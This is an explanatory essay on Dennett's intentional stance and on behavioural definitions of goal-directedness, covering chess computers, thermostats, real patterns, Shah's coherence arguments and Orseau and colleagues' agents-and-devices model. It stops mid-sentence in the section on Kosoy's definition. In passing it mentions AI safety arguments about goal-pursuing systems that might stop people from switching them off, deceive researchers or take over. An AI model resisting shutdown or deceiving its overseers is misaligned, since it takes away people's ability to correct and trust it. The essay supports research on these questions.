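# The intentional stance and rationality assumptions: why behavioural accounts of agency tie efficiency to goal pursuit

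## What the intentional stance is and where efficiency enters it

The intentional stance is a way of predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent. An observer works out which beliefs and desires the thing probably has, then expects it to do whatever would make sense for an agent with those beliefs and desires. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett set out the method in *Intentional Systems* (1971) and restated it in *True Believers* (1981). Most people use it without having heard of it. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an online guide to Dennett's view, gives the example of someone who sees two children pulling at opposite ends of a toy and concludes that both want it.

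Philosophers and computer scientists have since used the idea more ambitiously, to define what it is for a system to have a goal at all. Many of their definitions keep Dennett's rationality assumption, which is that the system does what it ought to do given the beliefs and desires the observer attributes to it. On such a definition, a system counts as more goal-directed the more efficiently it acts. This is slightly odd, since people pursue plenty of goals badly, and it has started a long argument.

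### A chess computer, predicted three ways

Dennett's main example in 1971 was a chess computer as seen by its human opponent, who can try to predict its next move in three ways.

From the physical stance, the opponent treats the computer as a physical object and applies the laws of nature to it. In principle, one could trace the energy of the input through every component until the machine prints its reply, but there are far too many variables for anyone to try. The physical stance is useful mainly when something breaks. For example, a person who notices that the machine has no power can predict, without any knowledge of chess, that it will do nothing.

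From the design stance, the opponent ignores the computer's material and relies on its program. Someone who knows the program can work out the move by following the instructions by hand, provided that every part does its job. The parts may be strategy-generators and consequence-testers at one level of description, or transistors and switches at another. Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues (2010), in *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts*, point out that Dennett never made clear whether this stance also presupposes a designer with intentions, and they propose splitting it in two. The difference hardly matters for predicting a chess move, because the opponent only needs to assume that the parts have functions and perform them.

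Dennett judged in 1971 that the best chess programs were already too complicated for even their own designers to predict in this way. So the opponent instead looks for the best move available to the machine and expects the machine to play it. This is the intentional stance, and it rests on two assumptions: that the machine works as its designers meant it to, and that the design is good enough to find the most rational move. In *True Believers*, Dennett gives the example of a computer that declines to take a knight because doing so would open a line of play that loses a rook. The opponent can predict this without reading any of the program's code. The method often doesn't single out one move, but it still narrows the options a great deal, since perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves in a typical position have any merit.

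Which move counts as most rational depends on what the observer assumes about the system. Dennett lists its goals and their relative weights, its constraints (here the rules and the position), and its information, "including misinformation". For instance, the computer's best move may depend on whether it has information about its opponent's weakness for exchanging knights and bishops. If the opponent is wrong about what information the computer has, the prediction can fail even though the computer plays perfectly. The prediction can also fail because the program has a flaw, which the opponent cannot detect from the intentional stance.

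Vermaas and colleagues describe an observer who moves from the physical stance to the design stance, and then to the intentional stance, to get predictions with less work, and who moves back when the predictions stop being accurate. They call the easier predictions more "efficient", using the word to describe the observer's method. To avoid confusion, from here on "efficiency" refers only to a property of the system under observation, as it does in definitions of goal-directedness.

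### Beliefs, desires, goals, policies and utilities

A belief is what an agent takes to be true, and a desire is what it wants to be true. Philosophers who explain beliefs through behaviour have trouble defining one without the other. On the dispositional account that *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes, to believe something is to be disposed to act as if it were true, given one's desires and circumstances. The same paper attributes to Dennett and the philosopher Donald Davidson the view that having beliefs and desires consists in behaving in a way that others can interpret as rational given those beliefs and desires.

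A goal is more than a desire. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe goals as mental states that control behaviour through a principle of rationality. Someone who wants to run the Boston marathon may never act on that desire, while someone with the goal of running it trains, eats properly and turns up at the start. Habits also affect behaviour, but they need not be rational. Psychologists distinguish habits from goals by changing the payoff. If an experimenter moves the water in a maze and a rat soon stops visiting the old spot, that is evidence of a goal; a rat that keeps going there is acting from habit.

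A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action after each history of observations. For the chess computer, it would give the probability of each reply after every possible sequence of moves. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, higher for outcomes the agent prefers, such as 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. The particular numbers are partly arbitrary. As Abel and Ho explain, drawing on von Neumann and Morgenstern's work on utility, multiplying them all by ten and adding three would give numbers (13, 8 and 3) that represent exactly the same preferences.

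In these terms, the rationality assumption is that an agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. An action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible results, each multiplied by the probability the agent gives to that result. An agent's beliefs and utilities therefore determine its policy. An observer who attributes goals on the basis of behaviour tries to reason in the other direction, from what the agent does to the beliefs and utilities that would lead it to do so.

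### The man and the closed café

"Doing well" at a goal can mean three different things. Accomplishment is how far a system can get towards its goal across different circumstances. For a chess computer, this is the range of opponents it can beat. Efficiency is how directly, or with how little effort, the system moves towards its goal in the world as it is, such as how few moves it needs to force a win. Belief-relative efficiency is efficiency judged in the world as the system believes it to be.

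The three usually go together and diverge only when the agent is mistaken. Suppose a man wants his morning coffee. The coffee is worth 10 units of utility to him, and every hundred metres of walking subtracts 1. His usual café is 300 metres away by the shortest route, and another is 700 metres away in the opposite direction. He is 95 per cent sure that the usual café is open and certain that the other is. By his own estimates, the usual café has an expected utility of 0.95 × 10 − 3 = 6.5, the far one 10 − 7 = 3, and staying at home 0. He sets off for the usual café by the shortest route, since a detour would only lengthen the walk.

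The café closed for good yesterday. He has walked 300 metres to a locked door, and his actual score is −3.

That morning he accomplishes nothing, though his accomplishment in the wider sense may be excellent, since he gets his coffee on nearly all other days of the year. His efficiency is also poor, because the sensible choice was in fact the long walk to the other café. But his belief-relative efficiency is perfect, because no other available action would have been better given what he believed.

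Dennett used a similar gap between belief and fact against the behaviourist psychology of B. F. Skinner, who wanted to predict behaviour without mentioning beliefs. In Dennett's example, a man learns to press the button under the longer of two pictures and then sees the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make one line look longer than it is. If the training had tied his response to the actual lengths, the illusion would not affect his choice, but everyone expects him to press the button under the line that looks longer. This reliable prediction depends on what he believes, and it's hard to see how an observer could make it without considering his beliefs.

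An observer across the street knows that the café has closed and assumes the man knows this too. With the probability of an open café set to zero, the walk has an expected utility of −3, which is worse than staying in bed, so a rational man who wanted coffee and knew the facts would not be there. But there is a bus stop outside the café. If reaching it is worth 10 to him, the walk has an expected utility of 10 − 3 = 7, and the observer concludes that he is taking the shortest route to catch a bus. The observer has credited him with true beliefs and full rationality but has got his goal wrong. Both explanations, that he wants coffee and thinks the café is open or that he wants the bus and knows the café is shut, predict the same walk.

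Dennett's rules give the observer some help. In *True Believers*, the default is to attribute to an agent all the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. Attributing a false belief requires a special explanation, which will consist mostly of true beliefs. For example, the man correctly remembers that the café was open on Monday and that it has opened every weekday for years. If he walked past the closing notice yesterday, the observer should assume by default that he knows about the closure, and he is probably going for the bus. If he was out of town, he is probably going for coffee. Dennett observes that when a prediction fails, people first adjust the information or goals they have attributed, and only later question the agent's rationality. But this doesn't settle whether the observer should revise the belief or the goal.

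The observer could keep watching. If the man rattles the door, reads the notice and walks towards the other café, the bus theory becomes less likely. If he returns to the locked door tomorrow and the day after, his behaviour begins to look like habit. Researchers disagree about whether further behaviour can always decide between a mistaken belief and a different goal, and there are formal results on the question.

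### Looking at behaviour or looking inside

A behavioural definition of goal-directedness refers only to what a system does, or would do, in response to its inputs. A structural definition refers to what is inside the system, such as a represented goal or a planning process. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) makes much the same distinction in AI research, between researchers who estimate goal-directedness from behaviour and those who train probes on a model's internal states.

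Dennett's account is behavioural. For him, a genuine believer is just a system whose behaviour observers can reliably predict from the intentional stance. He includes even a thermostat, which turns off the boiler "as soon as it comes to believe" that the room is warm enough. Someone who thinks that having a goal requires a planning process would have to exclude it. Dennett does discuss internal representations, but they are secondary. Once the stance works on an object, he writes, we try to interpret some of its inner states as representations, and only their role in regulating its behaviour could make them so.

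Some proposals are hard to classify. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) starts from a system's internal dynamics and checks whether they are consistent with the beliefs and goals of a rational agent. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a decision problem in which the agent cannot see the full state of the world. The check involves the system's internal states, but it establishes only that an interpretation fits.

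Efficiency enters most directly in behavioural accounts, such as a definition by MacDermott and colleagues. In the version that Rajcic and Søgaard discuss, a system is goal-directed with respect to a utility function to the extent that one can predict its behaviour well by assuming it optimises that function. In their example of a mouse in a maze with a piece of cheese, a mouse that turns at random scores lowest for the goal of reaching the cheese, and one that always makes the uniquely best turn scores highest. A mouse that badly wants the cheese but has no sense of direction would therefore also score low. Someone who could look into its brain and find the goal might object that it wants the cheese as much as any other mouse.

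So why should how well a system pursues a goal be part of what it is to have one?

Dennett argues that nobody can attribute goals to a system without assuming that it is rational. Definitions like MacDermott's make goal-directedness a matter of degree, depending on how well a goal explains or predicts the system's behaviour. One can also attribute goals without attributing beliefs, by judging how efficient an action is in the situation as it actually is. Some critics would weaken the rationality assumption to allow for agents with limited time, memory and computing power. Others want to separate having a goal from performing well, so that an agent can fully have a goal that it pursues very badly. A more sceptical position is that we cannot tell a mistaken belief from a different goal by behaviour alone, however efficient it is. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and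 Virgo, 2024) attributes to a system states that combine belief-like and desire-like features. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, because each one measures only how well some formal model fits the system.

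## Dennett's case that attributing goals requires assuming rationality

In *True Believers*, Dennett describes the intentional stance as a four-step procedure. The observer decides to treat the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and its purpose, works out what it ought to want on the same grounds, and predicts that it will act on its beliefs to get what it wants.

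Dennett's example from 1971 is a mouse that can see a cat waiting at the mousehole on the left and cheese at the one on the right. The mouse has working eyes, so it ought to believe that the cat and the cheese are there. Animals need food and need to stay alive, so it ought to want the cheese and want to avoid the cat. The observer can therefore predict that it will go right without knowing anything about this mouse's history or about maze experiments.

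The observer assumes by default that the agent's beliefs are true, as in the café example, and that the agent wants what nearly everyone wants: survival, absence of pain, food, comfort, procreation and entertainment. The observer also assumes that the agent wants whatever it believes to be the best means of getting these things. Attributing a bizarre or self-destructive desire requires a special explanation, just as attributing a false belief does. Speech lets the observer attribute much more specific desires, since nobody could work out from silent behaviour that a man wants a two-egg mushroom omelette and half a bottle of white Burgundy.

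These rules depend on each other, because which truths an agent ought to know depends on what it wants, and which means it ought to want depends on what it believes. Dennett accepts this circularity and looks for something outside it to constrain the attributions. Suppose explorers on a distant planet find things that move about, multiply and decay but otherwise resemble nothing on Earth. If these creatures evolved by natural selection, the explorers can find out what threatens and sustains them. From that they can estimate which goals would help the creatures survive and reproduce, and which information would be useful to them, and begin to attribute beliefs and desires on that basis. The attributions rely on the creatures' needs, the regularities in their behaviour, and the assumption that selection has designed them well.

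### Where efficiency enters

Dennett (1981), in *Three Kinds of Intentional Psychology*, condensed the procedure into three principles. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, quotes them before criticising them. In paraphrase:

1. A system has the beliefs it ought to have, given its perceptual capacities, what it needs to know, and its biography.
2. Its desires are likewise the ones it should have: to meet its biological needs, and to use whatever means of meeting them are most practical.
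3. It does what it would be rational for an agent with those beliefs and desires to do.

The third principle introduces efficiency. If an agent prefers to walk less, the rational act is the one that gets it what it wants with the least walking, as far as it can tell. This is belief-relative efficiency, and the man who walks to the closed café is fully efficient in this sense. But an observer who follows the first principle attributes mostly true beliefs, and when an agent's beliefs are true, the act that looks most efficient to it really is. So an observer who follows all three principles expects agents to take routes that are actually fairly direct, and looks for an explanation when they don't.

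The third principle also lets the observer reason backwards from actions to goals. An observer who sees the man walk straight towards the café can rule out the post office two streets to the north, because a man heading there would already have turned off. Without the assumption that he takes sensible routes, the observer could not rule out any goal.

### Three arguments for the assumption

Dennett gives his reasons in passing, in several places. They amount to three arguments:

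1. *Prediction.* A belief and a desire predict an action only if the observer also assumes something about how the agent gets from them to the action. Rationality provides the missing link.
2. *Identity.* What makes a state the belief that it is raining, and not some other state, is what it gives the agent reason to infer and do. A state that had no such connections would not be that belief.
3. *Design.* Evolution and human designers produce systems that roughly believe, want and do what they should. An observer who assumes rationality will therefore usually be right.

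The arguments from prediction and identity concern what attributing goals requires, while the argument from design explains why it works. Each supports assuming some rationality, but it is less clear whether any supports assuming perfect rationality.

### Prediction

An observer credits a mouse with believing that there is a cat on the left and that, if there is, it had better not go left. To predict that the mouse will go right, the observer must assume that it puts the two beliefs together. Otherwise, Dennett argues, the mouse might do "something utterly stupid", and attributing beliefs to it gives the observer no predictive power.

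The great advantage of this assumption is that it lets us predict what strangers will do. Dennett offers to bet that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians what seven times five is, more than nine hundred would answer thirty-five. He would make the same bet about any Martians humans could converse with. He needs no theory of human or Martian psychology, only the assumption that they can get the answer right and want to.

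But the prediction about the mouse requires one small piece of reasoning, not perfect rationality. Dennett accepts this in *True Believers*, where the observer starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downwards, and the agent need only be rational enough to reach the conclusions that matter in its present situation. He also describes a creature that infers B from "A" and "if A then B" on some subjects but not on others. An observer could still predict its behaviour by listing the subjects on which it reasons properly. Dennett objects that such lists grow more cumbersome with every flaw, until the observer has given up the assumption of rationality and is predicting from the design stance.

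This seems right for an agent with many unconnected flaws, but it's less convincing for an agent with one regular flaw. A chess player who always overrates her knights is easy to predict, perhaps easier than a perfect player, and describing her takes only one extra clause. An observer could also ask what they themselves would do in the agent's place, mistakes included, a method Dennett later described as a rival to his own. The argument from prediction therefore shows that the observer needs a dependable rule for getting from beliefs and desires to actions. Rationality is the obvious rule to try first, but others could also work.

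### Identity

Suppose a man is standing under a tree. This is evidence that he believes it is raining, but only if he wants to stay dry, and it is evidence that he wants to stay dry, but only if he believes the tree will shelter him. An observer could ask him, but his answer is evidence only if he wants to tell the truth. Dennett thinks an observer who insists on proving each attribution separately will always need to prove another one first. The observer can avoid this by assuming that, in general, people have the beliefs and desires they ought to have in their circumstances. Without that assumption, any behaviour would fit any belief, given a strange enough desire.

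*True Believers* illustrates the same point with a story about a man in a bar who telephoned a biologist to settle a bet about whether rabbits are birds, and swore when the biologist said no. Dennett doubts that the man could have believed that rabbits are birds, unless there is more to the story. Presumably he did not expect rabbits to have feathers or lay eggs, and if he expected of rabbits none of what people expect of birds, it is hard to say what his belief amounted to.

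Davidson reached a similar position by thinking about translation. Someone who meets a speaker of an unknown language knows neither what the speaker's words mean nor what the speaker believes. The only way to start translating is to assume that the speaker's beliefs are mostly true and consistent, which philosophers call the principle of charity. Dennett counts Davidson as an ally in holding that most of anyone's beliefs must be true, and defends the claim with the example of the ancient Greek philosopher Democritus. Even if all of Democritus's physics was false, he must have had a vast number of true beliefs about which house he lived in or what to look for in a pair of sandals. Dennett's third principle extends this charity from what people believe to what they do.

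This argument requires an agent's beliefs to be mostly coherent, because otherwise we couldn't tell which beliefs they were. Dennett resists specifying the required rationality more exactly. He considers the philosopher John Vickers's suggestion of listing, for each agent, the steps of reasoning that take it from one belief to another. A perfectly rational agent would have every valid step on its list. No real agent does, and something with an empty list would have no beliefs at all. Dennett sees no principled place to draw a line between these extremes.

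To explain why, Dennett imagines a population of poor chess players whose games contain, on average, three illegal moves that neither player notices. We would say that they play chess and sometimes break its rules, not that they play a different game that permits three illegal moves. Similarly, Dennett thinks that people who contradict themselves fall short of the standard for belief, and that lowering the standard to fit them would be a mistake.

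This is a good argument against including a quota of errors in the definition of belief. But it also implies that an agent can break the rules and still have beliefs, since the bad players are still playing chess. Stich wants to keep the stance but drop its idealised rationality, and Christopher Cherniak argues that a minimal standard of rationality is enough.

Dennett's comparison with chess is also harder to apply to goals than to beliefs. It works best for contradictions, which do look like illegal moves. But a chess move can be bad without being illegal, and a player who leaves her queen undefended may be trying as hard as anyone to win. An agent that takes a long route to its goal may also just be playing badly, and the comparison doesn't show that it has the goal to any lesser degree.

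### Design

In 1971, Dennett wrote that natural selection will leave creatures that respond appropriately to at least some of the common events in their environment. In *True Believers*, he made the stronger claim that evolution has made people rational, so that they have the beliefs and desires they should have. The chess computer owes its rationality to its programmers rather than to evolution.

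The weaker version is easier to defend. A duckling follows the first moving thing it sees after hatching, which is nearly always its mother but can be a person. Dennett remarks that we are inclined to say the duckling "believes" the person is its mother, but with heavy scare quotes, and that we hedge more the less adaptable the behaviour is. The duckling's evolved rule works well enough in ordinary ponds, and there was no selection pressure for one that also copes with experimenters.

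Selection also favours reproduction, so it doesn't guarantee that creatures will pursue their other goals efficiently. Dennett thinks that evolution has made people good at playing games, and that economists predict markets well because individuals come close to the ideal trader. This seems optimistic, since many people who want to win at chess play it badly. In any case, the argument from design gives observers a good reason to assume that certain systems are rational, but it doesn't show that an irrational system would have no goals.

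Dennett compares every attribution of beliefs to a loan of intelligence, which the theorist must eventually repay by finding mechanisms that need no intelligence of their own. He doesn't claim that his argument for assuming rationality explains how rational behaviour comes about. In his view, "Evolution did it" is true but doesn't identify those mechanisms.

### The lectern and the thermostat

If a modest amount of rationality is enough for having beliefs and goals, very simple things might have them. Dennett tests this idea on the lectern in his lecture room. One could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. It would then be perfectly rational, because it stays where it is.

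Dennett excludes the lectern because attributing beliefs and desires to it adds no predictive power. Everyone already knew that it would do nothing, and the observer made up a belief and a desire to match. On his account, perfect efficiency is therefore not enough for having a goal, since an observer can easily invent a goal that a motionless object pursues perfectly.

The intentional stance is slightly more useful for a thermostat. Dennett allows it about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, and fewer desires. An observer can use these to predict that the boiler will start when someone opens a window in winter, without knowing whether the thermostat contains a metal strip or a chip. The thermostat can also have false beliefs. If someone holds a candle under it in a freezing room, it will believe the room is hot and turn the boiler off, which is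 efficient relative to that belief.

An engineer can predict the thermostat's behaviour almost as easily from the design stance, and Dennett calls it as degenerate a case as could hold our attention for more than a moment. He includes it because he sees no point between thermostats and people at which real belief suddenly appears.

Systems differ in how many attributions fit their behaviour. A thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. The same mechanism, connected to different equipment, could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. Its behaviour supports only something like "the A is too F, so do K", and an observer could fill in the letters in several ways.

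Suppose that an engineer gives the device an eye that recognises shivering people, an ear so that people can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It also learns to choose its fuel, buy from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. Each addition requires more of its internal states and makes the device harder to install elsewhere without it going wrong. Fewer interpretations fit everything it does, until only one is left in practice, though others always remain possible in principle. Dennett is then willing to say that the device has beliefs about heat and about this particular room.

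Dennett adds a comparison with coded messages, which he takes from the computer scientist John McCarthy. The longer a message is, the less likely it is that two unrelated ways of deciphering it will both make sense. Dennett concludes that radically different interpretations of a whole human being are important in theory but negligible in practice. The comparison gives us reason to hope that more behaviour would settle the coffee and bus cases, but it doesn't prove that more behaviour always settles such cases.

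### Real patterns

Dennett holds that if the intentional stance reliably predicts a system, the system has the beliefs that the most predictive interpretation attributes to it. But no interpretation predicts perfectly, so we need to know how many predictions can fail before we should reject an interpretation. Dennett (1991) tried to answer this in *Real Patterns* with an idea from information theory.

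Dennett printed six small images, each made of 900 black or white dots. The same program produced them all by printing black bars on a white background, then adding different amounts of random noise. Sending an image dot by dot takes 900 bits. If only 1 per cent of the dots are wrong, it takes far fewer bits to send the rule for the bars and a list of the nine exceptions. Each position takes about ten bits, so the total is around 90 bits plus the rule. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, listing their positions takes more bits than sending the image dot by dot, but a more efficient code can still describe the exceptions in about 730 bits on average. If half of them are wrong, no code saves any bits and the bars have vanished. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data that uses it is shorter than the dot-by-dot version, whether or not anyone has found that description.

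A pattern is often useful without a list of its exceptions. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and allows for a high rate of error when he chooses his odds. Brown finds some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer mistakes but has to do much more calculation. Both can get rich. Brown might call Jones's pattern an illusion, but Jones can reply that he couldn't make money by betting on it if it were.

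A chess computer shows how much less work prediction can take when an observer attributes goals to a system. The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each tick, a cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If two are on, the cell stays as it is. If three are on, it will be on at the next tick, and with any other number it will be off. These rules are enough to build a general-purpose computer out of cells, including one that plays chess. A self-reproducing version would take about ten trillion cells. An observer could predict the computer's next move by applying the rules to every cell through hundreds of thousands of ticks. An observer who realised that the pattern was playing chess could look for the best move instead, and would be right most of the time.

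On this account, saying that an agent has certain beliefs and goals means that attributing them to it gives compressed predictions with a tolerable rate of error. The assumption of rationality is then an idealisation, like the perfectly rational trader of economic theory, and can be worth using even if it is false of every actual agent.

This also gives the clearest reason for connecting efficiency with goals, because attributing a goal does little to help an observer predict what an inefficient agent will do. A mouse in a maze might come to 900 junctions, each with one turn towards the cheese and one away from it. "It wants the cheese" works like the rule for the bars, and every wrong turn is an exception. Attributing the goal makes the description of the turns much shorter if the mouse makes nine mistakes, only slightly shorter if it makes 225, and no shorter if it makes 450.

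But the criterion doesn't always favour assuming perfect rationality. If the 225 mistakes all happen at junctions where the mouse ought to turn left, the description "it wants the cheese but hates turning left" is a few words longer and removes most of the noise. It attributes the same goal to a less rational mouse and predicts better, in the way that Brown predicts better than Jones.

Dennett insists that such patterns exist whether or not anyone needs them. In *True Believers*, he imagines Martians who can calculate the movement of every particle on Wall Street, and so can predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move as he dials to order 500 shares of General Motors. They would still miss something if they didn't see that countless other movements, by him or by someone else, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market.

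Observers may still be free to choose which pattern to use. Suppose Jones and Brown agree on most of what Ella believes and wants, but their interpretations sometimes lead to different predictions, even about matters of life and death. Each is sometimes right where the other is wrong, and neither can find a way to improve their interpretation. Dennett holds that there may then be no further fact about which set of beliefs is really hers. Davidson thought such differences harmless, like giving a temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Dennett replies that Jones and Brown may bet against each other, whereas switching temperature scales never changes a bet. Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how realist this position is, and proposes a stricter test, on which a system properly instantiates a pattern if a short program can compute the interpretation that maps one onto the other.

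### Agents that nobody has met before

Jack Koch brought this view to agent foundations, the part of AI safety research concerned with what an agent is. In *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, he argues that researchers should ask how well an observer with the available information can predict an AI system by attributing beliefs and goals to it, rather than whether the system will "really" be an agent. Internal representations of goals may help explain why the predictions succeed, and Koch thinks advanced systems may well have them, but he doesn't make them part of the definition of an agent.

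Dennett's explorers could start by assuming that living things want to survive. Koch also notes that an observer of an AI system has no such starting point, because artificial systems could want a much wider range of things than people do. This makes it harder to work out the system's beliefs and desires, since each depends on the other.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection in the comments. Arguments about the danger of AI usually concern what a system will do in circumstances nobody has yet observed. The intentional stance may have predicted a system's behaviour well so far, but this doesn't explain why it should keep doing so in new circumstances. Shah argued that explaining this requires something else, such as details of the mechanism or of how training shapes it.

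Koch replied that we can require an interpretation to hold in new circumstances before calling it good. He agreed that finding such an interpretation would take further assumptions about how the system works inside, but he saw these as additions to the stance, not replacements for it. This saves the definition but makes it much harder to know whether a system meets it. For animals, Dennett could use natural selection to explain why the predictions keep working, but even that explanation fails when the duckling meets an experimenter.

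## Definitions that ask whether a goal is the best explanation

Dennett supposed that a lectern desires to stay where it is, and its behaviour fits that desire perfectly. Goals can be invented in this way for much more than lecterns, since Shah (2018) showed in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* that any behaviour maximises some utility function.

The function can be built from any policy that specifies which action a system performs after each history. Let U(h, a) be 1 if the policy selects action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. The system scores 1 at every step and would score 0 for any other action, so it maximises U. A simpler version assigns 1 to the history that actually occurs and 0 to all others.

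One of Shah's examples is a robot that constantly twitches. A robot that wanted to twitch as much as possible might try to stop people from switching it off, but this one only twitches. It still maximises a utility function perfectly, as do an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with the letter A and one that looks up its actions in a randomly generated table.

Shah was replying to an argument about advanced AI. If an agent has incoherent preferences, some other strategy never does worse than the one it follows and sometimes does better. A very intelligent agent would presumably notice this and correct it, so we should expect it to look like a maximiser of expected utility, and many people think such maximisers are dangerous. Shah accepts that the agent would look like a maximiser but points out that the twitching robot does too. The danger comes from agents that pursue goals,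 and the argument doesn't show that the agent will have any.

The trick works only if utility can depend on whole histories, including the system's own actions. If utility could depend only on the state of the world at a given moment, many behaviours would no longer maximise anything interesting. But Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI system's utility function must be restricted to such states, and a function restricted in this way can't capture everything that people care about.

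Some utility functions therefore shouldn't count as goals. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018), Shah compares two programs that play noughts and crosses. One searches through continuations for the best move, and the other looks up the same move in a table. They play identically until someone reverses the rules so that three in a row loses. The first program still plays perfectly, while the second loses to almost anyone. A goal ought to help us predict what a system will do in new circumstances. "Win the game" does this for the first program, but "follow this table" only repeats what the second does. Shah admits that he has no theoretical way to separate real goals from fake ones.

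### Goals as shorter explanations

The physicist Max Tegmark calls behaviour goal-oriented if it is easier to explain by its effects than by its causes. When a footballer scores the winning goal, Newton's laws give the simplest explanation of the ball's flight, but the footballer's behaviour is easiest to explain by her wanting her team to score. Describing the ball as wanting to be in the net would make its flight harder to predict.

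Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, used the same idea to answer Shah. He agrees that we can describe every system as a maximiser of expected utility, but proposes that a system is goal-directed if this is the best way to describe it. He imagines sending someone a computer program that predicts the twitching robot. One program could print "twitch" over and over. Another could model the whole world, work out the consequences of every possible movement, and choose the one that scores highest on the robot's peculiar utility function. The second program would be far longer and no more accurate.

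The "best" explanation could be the one that takes the observer the least effort, even if it leads to a few more mistakes, as when Dennett's chess player predicts a computer by looking for good moves instead of working through its program. It could also be the shortest, so that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it does so by treating it as a maximiser. The first meaning makes goal-directedness depend on the observer, while the second makes it depend only on the choice of programming language. Switching languages can change the length of the shortest program by no more than a fixed amount, roughly the length of a translator between the two languages. That amount is less of a concern for complicated systems, but for something like a thermostat it could easily exceed the difference in length between the goal-based description and the mechanical one.

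Shah replied that if people use the proposal to argue that AI is dangerous, the same argument would apply to laptops. Many of his relatives treat their laptops as if they had goals, and this may be the best model they have, but they needn't worry about laptops taking over the world. Another participant answered that a definition of agency should include mice without implying that mice are dangerous. That seems right, but the laptop is still a problem for the version that depends on the observer. Under the shortest-program version, someone who wrote the laptop's software could tell the relatives they were mistaken.

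A third commenter doubted that the definition would be very useful in practice. To find out whether an AI system is best described as a maximiser, researchers would have to compare its behaviour with what various maximisers would do. If they already knew that much about its behaviour, they could check directly whether it would deceive them.

Tegmark's and Fernandez's proposals don't make clear how to weigh a simple explanation with errors against a complicated one without any. Formal versions must settle this, and each does so in a way that makes efficiency matter.

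### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the comparison into a calculation of probabilities. It describes a device by a rule that leads directly from inputs to outputs, and an agent by the utility function the agent tries to maximise. A stone thrown in the air is easier to describe as a device, because someone who claims that it wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it takes a curved path. The neural network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is easier to describe as an agent, even though it reacts to the board without any search. A mechanical description of the network would be an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

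The observer starts with equal confidence in the two kinds of description, then sees how the system behaves. If A is the probability of that behaviour averaged over all the agents under consideration, and D is its probability averaged over all the devices, Bayes' rule gives

probability that the system is an agent = A / (A + D).

In the model used by Orseau and colleagues, a goal explains behaviour better when the behaviour pursues it more efficiently. They assume that an agent takes one of the best available actions for its goal with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. They don't know ε, so they average over all its values from 0 to 1. Suppose an agent makes ten moves, and each time exactly one of the four directions is best for reaching its goal. If all ten moves are the best ones, the model gives the sequence a probability of 1 in 11. If seven are, the probability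 falls to about 1 in 36,000. If only four are, it is about 1 in 1.7 million, which is lower than the 1 in 1.05 million the same sequence would have if every move were chosen at random.

To test the method, Orseau and colleagues steered a triangle around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, which were the possible goals. A device could respond only to its last move and to what was in front of it, which still allows about 10¹⁴ rules. The table gives the negative logarithm of the probability of each path under the two descriptions. A lower number means a better explanation, and a difference of 1 means that the path is about 2.7 times as probable under the description with the lower number.

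| Path | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turning whenever there is a wall in front | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Changing target partway | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, narrowly |

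On its slow trip to the blue balloon, the triangle wastes 30 steps, yet its path is about 98,000 times as probable for an agent as for a device. The ratio for the direct trip to the magenta balloon is only about 940. The blue balloon's ratio is higher because that balloon is hard to reach, and a simple reactive rule would be very unlikely to get there. Each wasted step still counts against the agent explanation, but a wasteful agent can be more obviously an agent than an efficient one if its task is harder.

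The result for the path with the change of target depends heavily on which agents the observer considers. The figure of 30.3 comes from a model in which agents occasionally switch goals. If an agent must keep one goal throughout, the same path looks very roundabout, the figure rises to 92.1, and the triangle is classified as a device. The random path is also classified as a device, with a probability of 92 per cent, although no device explains it well. This happens because the method only compares the two kinds of description, so it has no separate category for a system that fits neither.

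Shah's trick doesn't work in this grid because the observer considers only the balloons as possible goals. In the general version, Orseau and colleagues would let the observer consider every utility function that a computer can calculate, but give each one a starting weight of 2 to the power of −ℓ, where ℓ is its length in bits. A utility function that lists everything the system does would be about as long as the list, so its starting weight would be tiny.

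This creates a different problem, because a device's rule can be any program, including one that works out what an agent with a certain goal would do and then does it. Anyone can therefore rewrite an agent as a device, and the description will be longer by only a fixed amount, however much behaviour the observer sees. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising devices for the time their programs take to run. But agents' planning time would not be penalised, so almost everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest doubling the penalty for the length of an agent's utility function. This is reasonable, but the factor of two seems fairly arbitrary, and borderline systems might change category if it were three.

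### Kosoy's goal-directed intelligence

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI safety researcher, proposed a definition that doesn't mention devices. It compares a policy with all the other policies that would do at least as well at the same goal. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there is some utility function U and some prior ζ such that, for every policy π′:

if E(π′) ≥ E(π), then K(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀‖ζ) + K(U) + g.

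The terms mean the following:

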